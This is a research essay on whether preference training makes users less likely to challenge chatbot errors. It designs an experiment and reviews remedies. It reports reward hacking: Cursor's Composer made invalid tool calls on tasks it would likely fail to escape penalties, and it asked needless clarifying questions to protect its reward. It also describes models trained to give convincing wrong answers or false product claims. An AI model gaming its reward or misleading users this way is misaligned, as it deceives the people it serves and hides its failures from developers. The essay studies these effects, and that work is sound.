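For example, if a model answers a yes-or-no question with a full sentence, the user might complain that they asked for one word. When the complaint is added to the context, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. If the user makes an unrelated request instead, the probabilities barely change, so the model gets almost no reward for the lack of a complaint. This also means the method can't learn from errors that users don't mention. Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations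 improved one small model on every benchmark tested.

Other signals leave out what users say. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, predicted satisfaction from features such as timing and abrupt changes of subject. Their method identified the conversation with the higher rating in 68% of pairs, about as often as a language model that read the whole transcript (70%). Combining the two raised this to 80%. Longer conversations tended to get lower ratings, and an objection usually makes a conversation longer. A reward built on this pattern might favor answers that users don't question, though Gooding and Grefenstette did not use such a reward to train a chatbot.

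### What companies said in 2026

Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to training after pretraining, although developers now also use synthetic data based on written principles. They discuss training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a possible risk, but do not say that Anthropic does it.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is more explicit about training on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor also trains its autocomplete model, Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, on which suggestions programmers accept and reject.

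Composer learned ways to avoid bad reactions without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward because this habit would otherwise have sharply reduced how often Composer edited code. Meta's models, by contrast, had asked fewer questions. User feedback can therefore push a model toward asking too many questions or too few, depending on how developers turn it into a reward.

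In a test of Composer 1.5, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and a measure of how often the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. These changes probably reflect some real improvement, because programmers can run the code and see whether it works. But users who check less would also complain less and keep more of the code, and Cursor's figures do not separate this effect from real improvement.

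## Designing a test that could settle the question

Wen and colleagues observed real people but made them judge every answer. In chat records, people reply as they please, but mostly to answers that nobody has fact-checked. A decisive experiment would combine free replies with errors that the researchers already know about. The researchers would randomly assign people to versions of one model from before and after preference training, give them ordinary work, and record how they deal with those errors.

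### Choosing the versions

The experiment needs a model with a public training history. As *Olmo 3* (2025) explains, the developers of that model family released every training stage, checkpoint and data set. Other researchers can therefore return to the SFT checkpoint and train it differently from there. Three groups of participants, or arms, would each use one version:

- the SFT checkpoint as it stands
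- the same checkpoint after preference training
- the same checkpoint after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

The correctness-only arm is needed because any further training can change a model in ways unrelated to the training's purpose. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open Swiss model, both reinforcement learning and preference training improved the model's handling of long documents, although neither stage trained on any. If users object less in both the preference and correctness-only arms than in the SFT arm, preference data may not be the cause. For a fair comparison, the two kinds of training should move the model about equally far from the SFT checkpoint, measured by KL divergence.

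An alternative that would require no new training is to compare the Apertus 1.5 checkpoints from just before and just after DPO. Because Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, the comparison would show what preference training adds to a model that has already learned from correctness rewards, but not how each kind of training affects the same SFT model.

Olmo 3's preference pairs came from language models, so researchers can't use its ready-made DPO checkpoint to test what happens when human raters miss errors. They would have to train the preference arm on human comparisons instead. They should also confirm that the training worked as intended before recruiting participants, since Chandna and colleagues traced much of an earlier result to faults that nobody had noticed.

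A single training run might also produce an unusual model, and testing it with more users wouldn't correct for that, so the researchers could repeat the experiment with another model family. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, used base, SFT and later checkpoints from seven families. Most of the later checkpoints were trained with DPO, but one family, Nemotron-Cascade, went through RLHF with a learned reward model.

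### Letting people work normally

Participants would use the chatbot to produce something such as a travel plan or a summary, and could consult it as much or as little as they liked. Nobody would ask them to evaluate the chatbot. All three versions would have the same name, interface and instructions.

Earlier experiments show that parts of this design are practical. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people each talked to four versions of a model under labels such as "Model A" and chose how many messages to send. But the researchers asked them to talk to each version long enough to form an opinion, which probably made them more critical than usual. Having each person try all four versions requires fewer participants, but someone who notices an error in one may check the next more closely, so a test of pushback should give each person only one.

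*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned people to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or no chatbot before they made a decision. The two chatbots differed only in their hidden instructions. Participants had up to four minutes to chat, and the half with the most engaged and relevant conversations earned a bonus. That bonus could itself encourage people to object. Pay in the new experiment should instead depend on the quality of the finished work and follow the same rules in every group, because Shaw and Nave found that a small bonus combined with feedback greatly increased how often people rejected wrong advice.

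Simulated users would be cheaper, but they react to errors differently than real users do. Huang compared real WildChat users with language models playing the same users. When the assistant disputed a user's position, the main simulator pushed back 21% of the time if the assistant was judged correct and 49% if it was judged incorrect. The gap was much smaller among real users. The simulator behaved more like a fact-checker than like someone with a question. A test with such simulators would probably exaggerate how often users object to wrong answers, and it might miss any effect that depends on users not knowing the answer.

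### Making the errors comparable

Random assignment makes the people in each arm comparable, but not the errors they see, which may be subtler after preference training.

One remedy is to match the errors across versions. Before the experiment, the researchers would ask each version many questions, several times each, and keep those that all three usually get wrong in the same way. They would build the tasks around these questions, so that participants in every arm would see the same false claims, with each version explaining them in its own words.

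The other remedy is to plant errors, though telling a model to make them may not work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, describes an attempt to make a model say something false about a candidate's materials. The model refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which revealed the plan. The test's designers now use a program to insert errors after the model has replied. Such a program might change the price of a museum ticket in a travel plan.

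Researchers can plant errors with a program that swaps one price for another, then test whether a warm tone or polished layout makes people less likely to question the same false price. Because the swap leaves the surrounding argument unchanged, it can't show whether the model has learned to defend its own mistakes. The experiment therefore needs both planted errors and errors the model makes itself, and the researchers should analyze them separately.

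The tasks should also contain true statements that sound surprising. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends this because someone who objects to everything would otherwise look like an excellent checker.

When a participant objects to a planted error, one version of the model may apologize and correct it, while another may repeat it and draw two more objections. The main measure should therefore be whether a participant challenged the error at least once. The researchers should avoid planting errors that could hurt someone who remembered them, and should tell participants afterwards what was wrong.

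### Recording what messages miss

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge rate on wrong answers | Share of known errors that a participant disputes in the chat | Look, detect and speak combined |
| Objections to right answers | Share of known right answers that a participant disputes, including the surprising ones | f, the rate of mistaken objections |
| Checks outside the chat | Searches, opened sources and test runs of code | Part of look |
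| Errors left in the finished work | Known errors that remain when the participant hands it in | Harm to the user |

People who don't know which version wrote the answers would label the replies using Biswas and Lin's categories, counting checking separately from challenging. The calculation should include everyone who received a wrong answer, even those who never replied. Huang found that real users were slightly more likely to leave after the assistant disputed their position, so excluding participants who didn't reply could distort the comparison.

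Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, show why the messages alone are not enough. They asked 77 people to rank 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarize a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot used GPT-4 with hidden instructions to include false information, such as 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip. A browser extension recorded scrolling, copying, pasting, typing, pauses and switches to other windows. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance by how much of the false information remained in the finished work.

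Some participants questioned the chatbot and then kept its errors. In the ranking task, Liu and colleagues found that nine people, all in groups with high overreliance, paused for a long time and then carefully edited a message to the chatbot. Their messages included questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant said they had discussed a disagreement with the chatbot and been convinced by it. If a test only counted pushback, this person would be classed as vigilant, even though objecting had not prevented the error.

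Other differences did not show up in the messages. While planning the trip, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text. In two of the tasks, some people with low overreliance began by scrolling slowly through the instructions. One wrote that they already had an idea of what they wanted to say before using the chatbot's suggestions.

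These patterns are useful leads but not yet reliable measures of vigilance. Liu and colleagues used a computer to sort short stretches of activity into 154 groups, kept 54 that passed consistency tests, and interpreted the 18 with notably high or low overreliance. Someone rushing to meet a 15-minute limit might also paste whole paragraphs without trusting them. Because the chatbot was instructed to stand by its errors, participants' objections achieved less than they might have with an ordinary assistant. The new experiment should let each version respond to objections in its own way.

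*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests further measures, such as how much a user's final text differs from the chatbot's and how often users open sources. It also points out that agreement with an AI is a poor sign of reliance, because the person may already have held the same view. Random assignment largely solves this problem for a comparison between versions, since about the same number of people in each arm would have made a given mistake on their own.

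These records don't show whether someone noticed an error and said nothing. After participants hand in their work, the researchers could ask them to mark any statement they had doubted while working. Some would spot errors only because they were asked, but this should happen in every arm.

### Separating ability from readiness to object

Suppose users of the SFT version challenge 30% of wrong answers and users of the preference-trained version challenge 25%. The second group may be worse at telling wrong answers from right ones, or less willing to object to any answer. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by also considering how often each group objects to right answers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends it for studies of people working with AI, because two groups can be equally accurate but require different amounts of evidence before they act.

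Let H be the share of wrong answers that users challenge and F the share of right answers that they challenge. The theory assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of wrongness, that these impressions follow a bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, and that users object when the impression exceeds a threshold. It then defines two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

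The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(30%) is −0.52. A higher d′ means users are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a higher c means they need a stronger impression that an answer is wrong before they object.

| Result | Wrong answers challenged (H) | Right answers challenged (F) | d′ | c |
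|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT version | 30% | 4.0% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Users become less ready to object | 25% | 2.9% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Users become worse at telling answers apart | 25% | 5.5% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

If the challenge rate falls by five points, objections to right answers can help explain why. If those objections also fall, users have probably become more reluctant to object. If they rise, users are confusing right and wrong answers more often.

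Readiness to object depends on how many answers users check, as well as on how polite they are. If users were as perceptive and outspoken as before but examined a sixth fewer answers, they would challenge 25% of wrong answers and 3.3% of right ones, for a d′ of 1.2 and a c of 1.3. General reluctance would give almost the same values. In the pushback formula, d′ mainly reflects *detect*, while c combines *look* and *speak*. The activity logs and the questions after the task would help to separate *look* from *speak*.

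A higher threshold can also be sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best one. In simplified form, users should object when the impression an answer gives is at least this many times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one:

(share of right answers / share of wrong answers) × (cost of a needless objection / cost of a missed error).

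Suppose a needless objection wastes one minute and a missed error wastes 15. The threshold for objecting is then 4/15, or 0.27, when 20% of answers are wrong, and 9/15, or 0.6, when 10% are wrong. Users of the more accurate model should therefore demand more than twice as much evidence before objecting. To keep this from distorting the comparison, the researchers should choose tasks on which the three versions are about equally accurate. They could add one ordinary task, with no matched or planted errors, to see whether better accuracy outweighs any loss of vigilance.

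If a participant never objects to a right answer, F is zero and z(F) is minus infinity. *Represented but misread* (2026), which used these measures to study how language models judge whether a text is AI-written, applied a standard correction that adds half an objection to each count and one answer to each total. This correction can mislead when counts are small. A participant who sees five wrong and 20 right answers and never objects would have corrected rates of 0.5/6 (8.3%) and 0.5/21 (2.4%). These give a d′ of about 0.6, which would suggest some skill at spotting errors even though the participant never objected. The researchers should therefore estimate d′ and c with one statistical model of all participants' responses that allows for differences between people, instead of averaging individual scores.

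The theory may not fit chat perfectly, but a pilot study can test this. *Represented but misread* told models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, which should change the threshold without changing d′. The pilot could likewise tell some participants that the assistant is often wrong and others that it is rarely wrong. If d′ changed considerably, the measure would not be separating ability from readiness in this setting.

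### How many people the experiment needs

A common formula gives the number of wrong answers needed in each arm to detect a difference between two challenge rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 30% to 25%,

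n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250.

This assumes that every wrong answer goes to a different person. If each participant sees five, the answers are clustered by person, as replies in the chat records are clustered by conversation. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, to 2,250 wrong answers per arm. This requires 450 participants per arm, or 1,350 in all. At the £12 an hour that *PRISM-X* paid, 90-minute sessions would cost about £24,000 in wages.

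Showing each person more errors saves less than one might expect.

| Wrong answers per participant | Wrong answers needed per arm | Participants needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 2,250 | 450 |
| 10 | 3,500 | 350 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 300 |

Showing each participant 20 errors instead of five would reduce the number of participants needed by only a third, and people who see 20 errors in one session are likely to grow suspicious. Five is a reasonable compromise. The researchers should draw each participant's five errors from a much larger pool, so that the result doesn't depend on a few peculiar mistakes.

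The correlation of 0.2 is a guess based on Biswas and Lin, who found 0.21 before adjusting for features such as topic and model, and 0.18 afterwards. Their figures describe replies to both right and wrong answers within a conversation. One person's reactions to errors across several tasks could be more consistent than that, or less. The experiment would need 350 people per arm if the correlation were 0.1 and 550 if it were 0.3, so a pilot study should measure the correlation first.

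The number of participants needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Earlier before-and-after studies implied that preference training might lower a challenge rate of 15% to 9%, or only to 14%. If each participant sees five errors, detecting the larger fall would take about 165 participants per arm, while detecting the smaller one would take about 7,000. An experiment with 450 per arm could therefore easily detect a fall as large as Wen and colleagues' data imply, but would probably miss the smaller one.

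### What a company could learn from a release

A company with millions of users could look for a one-point fall in how often users push back. It could run an experiment by releasing a new model first to a randomly chosen group of users, as Meta did when it tested training on Love reactions. The company might not want to give customers a model with no preference training, but it could compare models with less and more of the same training. If users challenged fewer errors as the amount of training increased, that would be strong evidence of an effect.

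The hard part would be finding enough wrong answers. Detecting a fall in the pushback rate from 15% to 14% takes about 19,500 wrong answers per version, even if each comes from a different user. If 10% of answers are wrong, someone has to check 195,000 answers per version. Using a language model to check them is risky because it may miss the same persuasive errors that users miss. The company could limit the test to errors that a program can detect, such as wrong calculations, code that fails to run and misquotations from an uploaded document.

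Company logs can also show whether users open sources, copy text or ask for a new answer, but usually not whether they search elsewhere. The company could contact a small random sample of users later to ask how things turned out, because the results of advice and planning may take days or weeks to appear, as Ibrahim and colleagues note.

#### Why comparing last year with this year misleads

It would be simpler to compare pushback before and after a release, but the users and their tasks change too. Suppose people challenge 40% of errors in technical help and 15% of errors in writing. If technical help accounts for 60% of the errors one year, the overall challenge rate is 30%. If its share falls to 40% the next year, the rate is

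0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 15% = 25%.

This is exactly the fall that the proposed experiment would look for, although nobody has become less vigilant at either task.

Users' habits also persist from one conversation to the next. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analyzed the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat conversations by 7,955 people. Users kept bringing new kinds of requests, but most settled on two to four ways of phrasing them within about five conversations. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, versus 2.5% for everyone else. Much of this gap may reflect lasting differences between people, although early and later use were still associated after the researchers allowed for those differences.

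If habits of objecting form in the same way, people who started with an error-prone chatbot may keep challenging its successor, while newcomers may never learn to. Pushback could then decline over several years because new users replace old ones. Zhu and colleagues did not study replies to wrong answers, so this is only a possibility.

They also found that people with more varied phrasing early on kept using the service longer. The users who remain after a year are therefore not a random sample of those who started, and they may differ in how readily they push back.

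A new model can also disrupt users' habits. Zhu and colleagues followed 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their first requests to GPT-4 differed more from their last requests to GPT-3.5 than those last requests differed from one another, which may mean they had started exploring again. If people also test a new model's limits, pushback could rise just after a release and fall as the novelty fades, even if the model stays the same. The people in this study chose to switch, so they may have been unusually curious.

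A company can avoid most of these problems by keeping a random group of users on the old model for several months. Both groups would then experience the same news, seasons and product changes. The company should compare everyone it assigned to each model, including people who stopped using the service, and analyze new users separately from those with established habits.

### Which results would confirm or refute the effect

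Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their main comparison and say how they will interpret each possible result. The main comparison would be between the challenge rates on matched wrong answers in the preference and SFT arms. The other measures would help explain any difference.

| Result in the preference arm, compared with the SFT arm | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Fewer challenges to errors, lower d′, more errors in the finished work | Preference training makes errors harder to recognize |
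| Fewer challenges to errors, similar d′, higher c, more errors in the finished work | Preference training makes users less likely to look or speak up |
| Fewer challenges to errors, more outside checks, no more errors in the finished work | Pushback falls, but users catch the errors elsewhere |
| Fewer challenges to errors, with an equal fall in the correctness-only arm | Further training in general is the likelier cause |

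If pushback did not fall similarly in the correctness-only arm, the first two results would confirm that preference training reduces pushback and that this makes users worse off on errors of the same kind. The two results would require different remedies. Lower error verifiability scores for the same answers would support the first interpretation.

Finding no statistically significant difference would not refute the effect, because a small or careless experiment could also miss it. The researchers would have to show that any fall in the challenge rate is too small to matter. With 450 participants per arm and a challenge rate of 30% in both, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3.6 points. That would rule out a fall of five points for this model and these tasks, but not a fall of one or two. If the observed fall were two points, the plausible range would run from a fall of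 5.6 points to a rise of 1.6, and the question would remain open. A clear rise in the challenge rate would be the strongest evidence against the worry, particularly if fewer errors also survived in the finished work.

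## Choosing a remedy and judging whether it works

A useful remedy should increase objections to wrong answers more than it increases objections to right ones, and it should leave fewer errors in the finished work. A rise in total objections doesn't show that a remedy works, because it is easy to produce. For example, a chatbot that ended every answer with "Are you sure I'm right?" would probably get more objections to right and wrong answers alike.

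Suppose a model gets 20% of answers wrong, and a reminder raises the rate at which users object to both right and wrong answers by five percentage points. Over 1,000 answers, users object to 10 more wrong answers and 40 more right ones. If each extra objection saves 15 minutes when the answer is wrong and wastes one minute when it is right, the reminder saves 150 minutes and wastes 40. With a model that gets only 1% wrong, the same reminder saves an average of 7.5 minutes and wastes almost 50.

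A remedy's effect also depends on which step of the pushback formula it changes. In the formula's first example, users notice 25% of errors and challenge 15%. Persuading them to mention every error they notice would raise the challenge rate to 25%, but they would still miss 75% of errors. If *look* and *detect* each rose from 50% to 70%, users would notice 49% of errors and challenge 29%. Speaking up helps mainly when the model can then fix its answer or the developer learns from the complaint.

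A small study suggests that asking a model follow-up questions may rarely change users' final answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people answered factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT, then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up messages, such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a wrong one in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

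### Rewriting the explanation

Making an explanation tidier does little to expose errors. Zhu and colleagues, who devised the error verifiability score, had a small model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in formal prose, or in a shorter form with the padding removed, without changing the final answer. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, every style lowered the balanced score for all three models tested, and the shorter form lowered it most.

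Rewording selected answers to sound uncertain didn't work either. The researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence, measured in three ways, and hedged the least confident ones. If confidence were a good guide to errors, hedging only some answers would have worked best, but in most cases the best result came from hedging all or none, and the gain was typically below two points. Even a well-placed hedge might do little in practice, since users in Biswas and Lin's chat records checked hedged answers only slightly more often.

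Zhu and colleagues had more success with two methods that add information. In one, reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares an answer with several alternative answers to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the explanation to point out the doubtful steps. In the discounted shirt example, if the alternatives gave the right price of $50, the new explanation would still conclude $48 but might include a warning that the discount applies to the original price.

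In oracle-rephrase, one model lists the checkable claims in an explanation, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) fact-checks each one, and the first model adds a visible note after any claim judged wrong or unverifiable.

The table shows how each method changed the share of correct verdicts, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over three models, with equal weight for answers that raters had first judged correctly and answers they had first judged incorrectly.

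| Benchmark | Answers | Restyling | Reflect-and-rephrase | Oracle-rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Wrong | −5.8 | +7.3 | Not tested |
| GSM8K | Right | −2.4 | +3.3 | Not tested |
| MATH500 | Wrong | +2.4 | +6.7 | Not tested |
| MATH500 | Right | −0.5 | +1.6 | Not tested |
| MMLU | Wrong | +1.5 | −2.3 | +10.6 |
| MMLU | Right | +1.9 | +5.1 | +2.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Wrong | −0.5 | −11.6 | +5.7 |
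| TruthfulQA | Right | +1.2 | +5.7 | +3.2 |

Both methods act on *detect*. On mathematics, reflect-and-rephrase helped raters catch errors without making them doubt right answers more overall. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw confident wrong answers from models, it made errors much harder to catch. With Tülu, the share of wrong answers that raters caught after first thinking they were right fell from 42% to about 20%, probably because the alternatives repeated the same misconception and made the answer look well supported.

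Oracle-rephrase depends on the fact-checker. If the checker knows a claim is wrong, a real product should usually correct the answer instead of adding a note to it. Zhu and colleagues kept the wrong answers to measure the effect of the explanation alone. Even with the notes, raters caught only 39% to 47% of the TruthfulQA errors they had first accepted. The raters were language models that had to judge every answer, so people who skim might catch fewer.

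### Showing sources and contradictions

Sources let users check an answer themselves. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult questions with two options each, along with prepared answers from a fictional chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could also write a follow-up question, but they received no reply.

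| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Follow-up when right | Follow-up when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% |

Adding sources to an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about six points and slightly increased acceptance of right ones. Follow-up questions fell from 28% to 19% overall, but participants went from questioning right and wrong answers equally often to questioning wrong answers twice as often as right ones. A developer who judged the change by the overall follow-up rate alone would have wrongly concluded that users had become less careful. Some follow-ups may have expressed curiosity instead of doubt.

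The best format depends on how accurate the model is. When half of the model's answers were wrong, participants gave the right answer 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, these figures would be 69.2% and 74.2%, because the explanation would more often persuade them of something true.

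Sources can prompt users to check an answer (*look*) and give them evidence for spotting errors (*detect*), but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the chatbot was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

The experiment also used unusually good sources, all of them real and relevant. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. If a model learned to attach impressive links that didn't support its claims, users who never opened the links might trust its errors more.

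Contradictions can also alert users to wrong answers. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The comparison involves only a few questions, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, but it suggests that software could help by highlighting conflicting statements. It also suggests that training that makes false arguments more consistent, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment, could make errors harder for users to notice.

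### Rewarding answers that a weaker model can check

Developers could also change what training rewards, but rewarding only correct answers may not help users catch errors. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

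The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In its "helpful" role, the prover's task is to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, to write convincing wrong ones. The next verifier trains on examples from both roles, which makes it harder to fool, and the game repeats.

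In the most successful version, the helpful prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution lies above the average for that problem:

- reward = +(score − average) for a correct solution
- reward = −(score − average) for a wrong solution

Any solution at or below the average gets −1. A wrong solution that scores two points above average gets −2, whereas a reward for convincingness alone would give it +2.

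Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded convincingness alone, people's accuracy did not change significantly, although that pilot study had design flaws.

This remedy targets *detect*, but it lowers accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% accuracy for the checkable model and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Over 1,000 problems, that is 400 errors instead of 200. If users caught 15% of the more accurate model's errors, they would miss 170. To miss the same number with the checkable model, they would have to catch 57.5% of its errors.

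Kim and Lee try to avoid this problem by training a solver to find the right answer and a separate translator to explain it in a form that a small verifier can check. During training, the translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer from the solver sound convincing. In tests on school mathematics, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 56.9% with the translator and 57.0% for the solver alone, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. The single model had no separate space to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its poor result. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

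Both methods need problems with known answers, and they could also fail if the verifier misses errors that matter to people. Kirchner and colleagues found that training became unstable with a very small verifier, and that a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

### Waiting to see what happens

Some answers look good only until the user acts on them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by showing the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. In a shopping task, for instance, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot trained on immediate ratings might falsely say that one of the televisions has it. A rater who learns that the customer bought the television and it lacked 8K no longer gives the false claim a good rating.

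Liang and colleagues used a language model as the rater in training, then tested the resulting chatbots with 200 people. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their needs, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
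| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

An unsuitable purchase scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. On average, customers of the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing, yet they rated the chatbot just as highly before they knew the outcome.

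The outcomes help the rater detect errors during training, so users get a chatbot that misleads them less. Users may have no more reason to push back than before, and Liang and colleagues did not measure pushback. Participants chose from fixed questions, so they could not dispute an answer in their own words.

The method could fail if the simulated outcome is wrong or the simulation ends too early. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator need not reward deception as long as it predicts outcomes without access to the chatbot's claims. But a simulator that has learned a false health claim would still predict a good result for someone who acted on it. Some harms take years to appear, and a simulation that stops after a week would miss them.

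### Rewarding the whole conversation

To give models more reason to ask clarifying questions, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for how the rest of the conversation goes. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation several times, and the reward is the average of

task success + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1).

A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. The number of tokens measures how much the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for length.

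Wu and colleagues tested a small Llama model in simulated conversations about hard mathematics problems. The model answered correctly 11.0% of the time, or 12.5% when instructed to ask questions. The best version trained on the new reward answered correctly 16.5% of the time. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the new training increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Wu and colleagues did not report how often people caught the assistant's errors.

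A model that asks clarifying questions can prevent errors that users would otherwise have to detect, so pushback might fall for a good reason.

The reward could also discourage useful objections, because a dispute adds tokens. If the task has a known solution, the reward lost by ending on a wrong answer can outweigh the savings from a shorter conversation. Without one, the model might get more reward by ending the conversation before the user raises a doubt. Simulated users add another risk, because Huang found that they challenged wrong answers much more often than real users did. A model trained with them might learn to guess and rely on corrections that real people rarely make.

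### Making users think before they accept

An interface can ask users for their own judgment before it shows the AI's, a step researchers call a cognitive forcing function. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes others that delay an answer or prompt people to consider risks and alternatives. These steps mainly affect *look*. Asking for a first judgment might also keep users aware of what they don't know, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that just seeing a chatbot's answer made people much less willing to say "I don't know".

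Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Zhu and colleagues, this study and other attempts to curb overreliance reduced it without improving appropriate reliance. People may accept fewer wrong answers only because they are more reluctant to accept any answer, which would not meet the standard for a useful remedy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that people less inclined to think hard are more likely to overrely on AI, so those who most need the extra step may be the quickest to click through it.

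The delay can also take more time than it saves. Under the earlier assumptions about time, checking 1,000 answers from a model that is wrong 10% of the time takes 1,000 minutes and saves only 750. If a warning system could pick out 200 answers that contained 60 of the errors, checking only those would take 200 minutes and save 450. Such a system is hard to build, as the failure of targeted hedging shows.

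Lee and colleagues built a system for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer. It draws on a database of facts about foods, chemicals and diseases, and lets users correct what it retrieves and generate a new answer. They had first watched five people use an earlier version, an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. Some anchored on the chatbot's answer or trusted the tables too much. When asked why spinach is good for gout, the earlier version failed to look up spinach, and users could discover this only by noticing that the word was missing from a table.

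Six people with experience in food science then tried the new system. They inspected the evidence before seeing the answer, and some traced discrepancies to particular facts or search steps. There was no comparison group. Although the participants knew the subject, they could not verify information that was missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge.

In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose showing users where several AI models disagree instead of a single agreed answer, but they did not test this with users. Seeing disagreement would give people a reason to check the answer and suggest where to look, but it would not reveal an error that all the models share. Reflect-and-rephrase probably has the same weakness on common misconceptions.

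### Choosing a remedy and testing it

The right remedy depends on why users don't challenge errors. If they rarely check answers, a forcing step on risky ones is a sensible first attempt. If they check but can't tell what is wrong, sources or an outside fact-check should help more. If the answer depends on something only the user knows, the model should ask. Users who find errors but say nothing need an easy way to report them and a model that responds well, which none of these remedies directly provides.

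The experiment proposed earlier could also test a remedy if researchers randomly assigned people to use the same model with or without it. They should record how much time people spend. The test should last several weeks, because users may read a new warning carefully at first and later dismiss it without reading it.

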